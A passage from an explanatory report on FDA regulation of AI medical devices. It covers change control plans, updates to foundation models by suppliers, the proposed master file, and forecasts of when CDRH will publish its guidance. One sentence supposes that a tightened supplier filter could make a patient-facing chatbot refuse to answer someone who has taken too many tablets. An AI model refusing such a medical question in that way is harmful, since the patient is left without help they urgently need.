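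The plan's acceptance threshold requires the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85 percent. If the retrained tool finds 276 of the 300 cases, its sensitivity is 92 percent and the interval starts at about 88 percent, so it passes. If it finds 264, its sensitivity is 88 percent but the interval starts at about 84 percent, so the company cannot release it. The plan sets a similar limit for specificity because a tool that flagged every patient would find every collapsed lung.

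The tool also has to keep working on the old machines. The company runs both versions on 400 X-rays from those machines, each showing a collapsed lung. The old version finds 368 and the new one finds 364, a drop of one percentage point. Their results differ on 24 cases, which gives a confidence interval from a drop of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.4. The plan requires the whole interval to exclude a drop of five points or more, so the update passes.

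The FDA wants companies to compare each update with the original device as well as the version it replaces. Otherwise, five updates could each pass a comparison with the previous version while losing two percentage points of sensitivity, reducing it from 92 to 82 percent overall.

The FDA asks whether a company has criteria for returning to an earlier version of its model, but lets the company choose them. The X-ray company installs the update at three hospitals first and compares the tool's flags with the radiologists' reports. It restores the old version if the new one misses 26 or more of the first 200 collapsed lungs. A tool that still finds 92 percent of cases would trigger a rollback about one time in 100, while one that finds only 85 percent would trigger it about four times in five. After a rollback, hospitals have to stop using the tool on the new machines, because the company never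 validated the old version on those machines.

Before the update, the company tells each hospital which machines the tool will support, how well it performs on them, what data the company used, and whether to expect more alarms. It also updates the labelling, which should already state that the device has an authorized plan. The FDA advises against describing changes not yet in the available version, because that could mislead users.

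### A change outside the plan

If the company later trains the model to find misplaced feeding tubes too, it cannot add this function under its plan, however accurate the function is, because the plan covers only collapsed lungs. The FDA discusses the reverse case, in which the maker of the feeding tube tool adds detection of collapsed lungs. The maker needs a new submission even though the new function performs as well as the old one.

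A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the company doesn't follow its protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission. The X-ray company could easily have a similar problem if its protocol names three radiologists to judge the test images and one of them leaves. The company should specify the radiologists' qualifications instead of their names, and explain how it will replace anyone who leaves.

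### When another company controls the model

The X-ray company decides when to change its model, but the blood pressure company may not be able to, because its chatbot runs on a foundation model that the supplier can update or withdraw. In its summary of the November 2024 advisory committee meeting, the FDA noted that foundation models may not themselves be medical devices and may change rapidly. A supplier may therefore have no duty to consult the FDA before an update, even though the device maker is responsible for how the update affects patients.

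CDRH is considering a range of controls for changes to generative AI devices, from documenting the change in the manufacturer's quality system to getting FDA authorization before it takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter. In the discussion paper, CDRH asks which changes companies should be able to handle within their quality systems and how device manufacturers should detect and respond to a supplier's updates. For supplier updates, it mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms, according to Covington.

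The simplest technical control is version pinning, where the chatbot requests a particular version of the model instead of the newest one, so a new release does not reach patients until the company has tested it. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for version pinning now.

Pinning a model version works only while the supplier keeps offering it. Some of the device's behavior may also change despite pinning. Hall Render notes that third-party models may influence what a device refuses to discuss and how it formats its answers. A supplier may control some of this with filters outside the model. If the supplier tightened a filter, the chatbot might start refusing to answer a patient who has taken too many tablets, even though the model had not changed.

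A company could avoid these problems by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own servers. The supplier could not change or withdraw that copy. But the company would have to maintain and secure it, and might have to accept a less capable model.

Hall Render recommends reviewing supplier contracts for update notices, version control, audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans. The notice period should cover the time needed to replace the model. If the blood pressure company needs three months to test a new model and another six to get it through FDA review, 90 days' notice of a withdrawal would leave its patients without the chatbot for six months. A start-up may struggle to get nine months' notice from a large supplier. It could instead test a second model from the start and seek authorization for both, but that would make its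 submission considerably more expensive.

A long notice period could delay a supplier's fix for a dangerous fault. CTA, the technology trade association, warned the FDA in a letter about generative AI that applying rules built for physical devices could undermine rapid safety updates. The contract could let the supplier make urgent fixes immediately if it tells device makers the same day. The device maker could then retest its chatbot and switch off any feature that no longer works properly.

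**Detecting an unannounced update.** A supplier may update its model without notice, so the device maker should also check for changes itself. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own. The blood pressure company could log the version number the supplier reports and send the model a fixed set of questions every night. If an update changes the answers to 2 percent of possible questions, a random set of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected question. If the model's answers vary even without an update, the company has to look for larger changes.

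When an update changes a chatbot's answers, they may be better, worse or just worded differently. To find out which, the company can repeat its original benchmarks on the finished chatbot. Wilson Sonsini reports that CDRH envisions this retesting after events such as a change to the underlying model. The company would also need to retest after changing its own prompts, retrieval system or guardrails.

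Suppose a new version of the model raises the chatbot's overall score from 96 to 97 percent. But the chatbot misses nine of 3,000 test emergencies with the new version, up from one with the old. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance, and nine misses is three times the company's limit of one in 1,000. The company should keep the old version even though the new one is better on average.

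### Can a plan cover a model that doesn't exist yet?

If the new version passes, the company would like to use it without a new submission. A change control plan could allow that in principle, but the FDA wants a specific description of each change, and the company cannot describe a model that its supplier hasn't built. Hall Render sees a tension between such plans, which depend on defining changes in advance, and generative systems, which may change in ways that are hard to predict.

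Innolitics has described a plan as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved." On that view, the chatbot's maker could specify the tests in detail but not the model, and any version that passed could go into the chatbot. This fits CDRH's emphasis on the finished device. Lenz also thinks plans could help with devices that change continuously.

But the company wrote its tests around the old model's failures. The old model might ignore photographs, for example, while the new one interprets a picture of a rash. The chatbot could then pass every blood pressure test and still have a new medical function that nobody reviewed.

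A plan seems easier to justify when it covers minor updates to the same model and includes new test cases, a limited first release and a technical block on new functions. A company switching to a completely different model will probably need a new submission, unless the FDA's planned draft guidance is more flexible.

### The proposed foundation model master file

The blood pressure company may also be unable to tell the FDA much about how its supplier built the model. CDRH asks whether suppliers could give that information directly to the FDA in a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File.

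The FDA already uses a similar arrangement for drugs. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company may not want to share its ingredients or manufacturing process with the drug companies that buy its capsules, but the FDA needs this information to assess drugs that use them. The capsule maker can give the details to the FDA confidentially in a master file and let its customers refer to the file in their applications.

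The FDA also has a master file program for devices. According to Innolitics, the agency suggested in the minutes of a 2024 pre-submission, two years before the discussion paper, that the program be used for foundation models. The model's supplier would submit a file, and each device maker could cite it in a marketing submission with the supplier's permission.

Hall Render lists what the file might contain:

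- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails
- results on health care benchmarks and in different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

Wilson Sonsini thinks this could make review more efficient. If fifty device makers build on the same model, reviewers could read one file instead of fifty incomplete descriptions. The file could also resolve part of the dispute over training data in the 2025 draft.

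A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The same model might draft radiology reports in one product and advise patients about blood pressure in another, so each device maker would still have to show that its finished device is safe and effective.

Confidentiality could also create a problem for the device maker. Suppose the file shows that the model often misreads doses written in Spanish. The FDA's reviewer would know this, but the blood pressure company, which has to design the tests and protect its patients, might not. The reviewer might have to ask for more testing without being able to explain why. Suppliers should therefore publish known weaknesses and use the file only for trade secrets. They would also have to update the file for each new version, or reviewers could be reading about a different model from the one in the device.

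CDRH recognizes that model developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A large supplier can sell its model to device makers without filing anything, and medical devices are probably a small part of its business. A detailed record of its training data could expose it to copyright claims, and a promise to announce updates in advance could slow its other work.

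Innolitics argues that openness could give a supplier an advantage, since its customers would have an easier time with FDA review. It suggests that suppliers put the relevant information in their public model cards. These would help device makers more than a confidential file would, because device makers could read them. The argument seems strongest for smaller suppliers that want health care customers. The largest suppliers may attract device makers anyway because their models perform best.

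The FDA could encourage model suppliers to submit master files by stating which questions a device maker would no longer have to answer if it cited one. Device makers could also require suppliers to submit a master file and give notice of updates as conditions of purchase, but a small company is unlikely to secure those terms alone.

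## Judging whether the FDA will publish on time

CDRH intends to publish both AI documents by 30 September 2027, when the fiscal year ends. A company waiting for them can check whether the FDA met earlier plans, because the agency posts its lists every year and reports which guidance it has issued.

### The AI guidance on earlier lists

CDRH did not make guidance on AI devices a top priority in the fiscal 2023 lists it posted on 17 October 2022, according to Citeline's *Guidance On Regulating AI As A Medical Device Not Top 2023 Priority*. A year later, when AI had reached the A-list, Citeline's *What A Difference A Year Makes; AI Makes The A-List* described Bradley Merrill Thompson, an industry lawyer, as having been "heartbroken" about the 2023 lists.

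The fiscal 2024 A-list included two AI documents, a first draft on lifecycle management and marketing submissions (which became the 2025 draft) and the final guidance on change control plans for AI devices. CDRH published neither that year. MedTech Dive reported that CDRH finished only one of the three final documents it had prioritized, which covered the remanufacturing of devices. CDRH put both AI documents back on the A-list for fiscal 2025 at the same stages.

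This time CDRH published them early, with the change control guidance on 4 December 2024 and the AI draft on 7 January 2025. The FDA's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* lists six other documents with that January date. President Trump took office 13 days later. From 9 January to 28 May 2025, the report lists only Level 2 guidance, the FDA's category for minor changes and descriptions of existing practice. If the AI draft had taken a few more weeks, companies might have waited until the summer for it.

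For fiscal 2026, CDRH put the final AI guidance on its B-list with two other documents. It published the other two, on weight-loss devices in March 2026 and on human factors by the summer, but did not finish the AI guidance. CDRH director Michelle Tarver said in April 2026 that the agency was going through the comments so it could issue the final version, MedTech Dive reported. The comment period had closed a year earlier.

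A document's place on the lists is a fairly weak predictor of when it will appear. The robotic surgery draft was only on the fiscal 2026 "under construction" list, yet CDRH published it on 24 September 2026. The January 2026 revisions on decision support and wellness products, which mattered more to AI developers than anything on that year's A-list, were on none of the three lists.

### How often A-list documents come out in their year

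The table compares each A-list as CDRH first posted it with what CDRH published before the year ended.

| Fiscal year | Documents on the A-list | Published within the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| 2026 | 8 | at least 5 | at least 63% |
| Both years | 26 | at least 15 | at least 58% |

The fiscal 2025 list had 11 final and seven draft topics, according to In Compliance's *FDA Releases List of Proposed Guidances for FY 2025*. The FDA counts ten published documents, but its report of guidance issued marks only eight as A-list items. The report seems to have missed two, on device shortages and on tests for emerging pathogens, which MedTech Dive had described as priorities for that year. Both have the same date as the AI draft, so CDRH published four of its ten A-list documents that day.

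The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* reports a better result for fiscal 2025, with 11 of 15 documents published, or 73 percent, across the A-list and B-list. But the two lists originally had 20 documents. The 15 are the 11 that CDRH published and four that it decided to abandon, which leaves five unaccounted for. CDRH had moved at least one of the five, a revision of the policy on device software, to the next year's list. If the FDA leaves postponed documents out of the total, its figure measures how often it publishes guidance rather than abandoning it, and can't be used to judge how often it publishes on time.

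The FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* shows three A-list documents in the first quarter, on quality system information, menstrual products and real-world evidence. CDRH's log of updates lists two more, on patient preferences in March and respirators in April. For most of the rest of the year, the log does not list the other three: final guidance on change control plans for all devices and on tests for emerging pathogens, and the software policy. Fitzgerald (2025) had singled out the software policy as likely to affect many manufacturers.

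Because CDRH published the real-world evidence guidance in December 2025, the unnamed holdover on the fiscal 2027 A-list is probably the change control guidance or the one on emerging pathogens.

CDRH tends to publish A-list documents early in the fiscal year or miss the deadline. Nine of the 15 in the table came out by the end of January, and 13 by the end of June. Of the 13 documents still outstanding at the end of June, CDRH is known to have published only two by 30 September. If the AI documents have not appeared by July 2027, they will probably miss the deadline.

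The early successes may be of little use in predicting whether the generative AI draft will be on time, though. CDRH published two of its fiscal 2026 priority drafts on 27 and 28 October 2025, in the first month of that fiscal year, so they must have been almost finished when it listed them. It listed the generative AI draft while the public was still commenting on the discussion paper.

### The three-year commitment

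Under its agreement with industry, CDRH also aims to act on 80 percent of its drafts within three years of the end of their comment periods, and on all of them within five, as resources permit. Of the 118 drafts issued from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2022, it acted on 106, or about 90 percent, within three years.

For the AI draft, the three years end in April 2028, more than six months after the A-list deadline, so CDRH could miss its plan for fiscal 2027 and still keep this commitment. "Acting" also includes withdrawing a draft, reopening the comment period or issuing a new draft. If CDRH issued the second draft that MDMA requested, it would meet the commitment, but companies would still have no final guidance.

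The final version of the AI guidance is not unusually late so far. The real-world evidence guidance took two years to go from draft to final, and the AI draft won't be two years old until January 2027. If CDRH publishes the final version on the last day of fiscal 2027, the AI guidance will have taken almost 33 months.

### From discussion paper to guidance

The FDA has already taken one AI policy from discussion paper to guidance. It published a discussion paper on how to regulate AI devices that change after release in April 2019, and an action plan in January 2021. It issued the first draft guidance on change control plans in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. The broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices came out in January 2025, five years and nine months after the discussion paper.

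CDRH published its generative AI discussion paper on 18 August 2026, so it has given itself a little over 13 months to produce draft guidance. The fairest comparison is the four years between the 2019 paper and the first draft on change control plans. At that pace, the generative AI draft would appear in August 2030.

There are good reasons to expect CDRH to be faster this time. The COVID-19 pandemic began less than a year after the 2019 paper, and CDRH had to deal with large numbers of tests, masks and ventilators. It also had little earlier work on AI to build on at the time. Now it can use its guidance on change control plans and the 2025 draft, and its advisers have discussed generative AI at two meetings.

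Generative AI is a harder subject, however. As Covington (2026) noted, CDRH has not said how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk. Its staff may find this the hardest part to agree on.

CDRH could meet the deadline more easily by narrowing the document. A draft that covered only benchmarking, for example, would count as a publication on generative AI devices but leave risk rating, monitoring and supplier updates for later. A company should check what the draft covers before concluding that the FDA has kept its promise.

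Even if CDRH publishes the generative AI draft on time, final guidance would be a long way off. The change control guidance took about 20 months to go from draft to final, and the real-world evidence guidance took 24. If CDRH publishes the draft in September 2027 and then works at the same speed, the final version will arrive between May and September 2029, by which time foundation models will have changed a great deal.

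### More than 500 comments

The 2019 paper drew about 130 commenters, according to Citeline's *A Brave New World*. Most wanted clearer terms and light regulation of software updates. The generative AI paper drew more than 500 comments, and RAPS describes their advice as widely varied and competing.

Reading the comments should not take long. At an hour per comment, one person could read 500 in about three months, and CDRH can divide them among several people. The bigger problem is that hospitals and manufacturers each want the other to do more of the monitoring, so no wording will please both.

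But CDRH does not have to resolve these disputes in a draft. It can choose one approach, describe an alternative and ask for comments on both. The disputes are therefore more likely to delay the final version than the draft. CDRH received only 46 comments on its draft guidance for AI-enabled devices, yet it had still not finalized that guidance when it drew up the fiscal 2027 lists.

Industry also has mixed feelings about speed. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce held a meeting on AI in health care with more than fifty leaders, including FDA officials, and says the meeting showed the need for greater regulatory clarity. But the Chamber also warns the FDA that a framework that is too strict or too loose could discourage investment. Its members might prefer a good draft in early 2028 to a poor one in September 2027.

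### Staff and user fees

The FDA lost thousands of staff in 2025. By October 2026, CDRH's leaders were focused on rebuilding, and Tarver said the center was on a "recruiting tear", according to RAPS's *Tarver*. New staff need training, so people who join in late 2026 may not help much with a difficult document due the following September.

Staff shortages affect guidance more than product reviews because the FDA has agreed with industry on deadlines for reviews. CDRH says it often moves staff from guidance to reviews. A rush of new AI device submissions could therefore delay the guidance that device makers are waiting for.

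CDRH kept publishing guidance despite the cuts. It published four A-list documents between the end of May and the end of September 2025, after the main layoffs, and at least five in fiscal 2026. But it also promised fewer, with eight documents on its fiscal 2026 A-list instead of 18. The fiscal 2027 A-list again has eight, and CDRH would publish about five of them if it kept to its fiscal 2026 pace.

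The law that lets the FDA collect fees from device companies expires on 30 September 2027, the same day as the guidance deadline. In a July notice, FDA (2026) invited comments on a successor covering fiscal 2028 to 2032. The agency must send Congress its final commitment letter by 15 January 2027, and Congress must pass the new law by the end of September, according to MedTech Dive. The draft agreement calls for more openness about hiring but sets no specific hiring goals. FDA officials say the agreement focuses on making reviews more consistent rather than shortening them further, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

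The renewal will not provide new money in time to help with the fiscal 2027 list. It could still slow work on the list, because the same senior officials have to explain the agreement to Congress and approve important guidance. President Biden signed the last renewal on the day of the deadline, 30 September 2022. If Congress waits that long again, CDRH will spend the summer of 2027 unsure of its budget, although its officials were optimistic about the agreement in October 2026.

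### Politics and shortcuts

The Trump administration's preference for lighter regulation could help or hurt the plan. In a statement quoted by Knobbe Martens, Rick Abramson, who heads CDRH's Digital Health Center of Excellence, presented the discussion paper partly as a way to enable beneficial innovation. Officials who want generative AI devices on the market have a reason to tell companies what evidence will be enough, but those who see guidance mainly as a burden might delay it or cut parts that CDRH's reviewers consider necessary.

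The FDA can act quickly when its leaders want something. For example, it skipped public comment on its January 2026 revisions. *Regulatory must reads* (Stowe, 2026) describes a wider shift towards Level 2 guidance that quarter and warns that bypassing the comment process often creates uncertainty.

CDRH would struggle to justify this shortcut for generative AI, because a first policy on a new kind of device is neither a minor change nor an existing practice. The FDA can also put major guidance into effect immediately if it decides that prior comment is not feasible or appropriate, but that would be an odd claim after it asked the public 26 questions. CDRH could more plausibly use the shortcut for smaller matters, such as a short question-and-answer page on how to document a foundation model, published while it was still preparing the full draft.

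The public has already commented on the draft AI guidance, so CDRH does not need a shortcut to finalize it. It only has to decide what to change.

Draft legislation that a senator released in October 2026, reported by RAPS, adds some uncertainty. A law can speed up guidance. The FDA had gone almost four years without publishing a draft on change control plans, then published one about three months after Congress authorized the plans in December 2022. But while a bill is pending, CDRH may prefer to leave the parts that depend on it out of the guidance, especially monitoring after sale. New AI powers could become law as part of the user-fee renewal, which Congress can hardly fail to pass, but the renewal would probably pass too late to shape a draft due the same day as the renewal.

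### The odds for each document

The final guidance on AI-enabled devices has perhaps a two-in-three chance of appearing by 30 September 2027, a little better than the general record of A-list documents. CDRH has a complete text, has been working through the comments since at least April 2026, and has now moved the document from the B-list to the A-list. The main reasons for doubt are that the document has had earlier delays and that CDRH finished everything else on last year's B-list first.

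The generative AI draft has perhaps a 40 percent chance of appearing on time. CDRH would need to produce it more than three times as fast as the first AI draft, with fewer staff than it had before the cuts. But it is the only draft on the A-list, so no other priority drafts compete with it. This is a rough estimate, and a narrow draft would be considerably more likely to appear on time than one covering the whole discussion paper.

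CDRH issued a draft on electronic applications for device studies on 27 October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on submitting IDEs via eSTAR ahead of transition*. The center is still producing guidance in the new fiscal year, but this draft is not on the A-list and is little evidence of how the harder AI work is going.

### Dates to watch

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the FDA has to post an updated list of the device guidance it has issued. Comparing the titles with the A-list is safer than relying on the FDA's markings, since the agency appears to have marked two documents wrongly in fiscal 2025.

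| Date | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | The FDA's commitment letter to Congress on user fees. A late letter would make a last-minute renewal more likely. |
| About 30 January 2027 | The report for October to December. In each of the past two years, CDRH had published at least two A-list documents by the end of December. |
| Spring 2027 | Progress on the user-fee bill, and whether anyone adds AI powers to it. |
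| 30 June 2027 | Whether either AI document is out. If not, the past two years suggest it will probably miss the deadline. |
| 30 September 2027 | The end of the fiscal year and of the current user-fee law. |
| October 2027 | The fiscal 2028 lists. A missed document that stays on the A-list is probably close to completion, while a move to the B-list or "under construction" suggests a longer wait. |
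| April 2028 | Three years since comments closed on the 2025 draft. |
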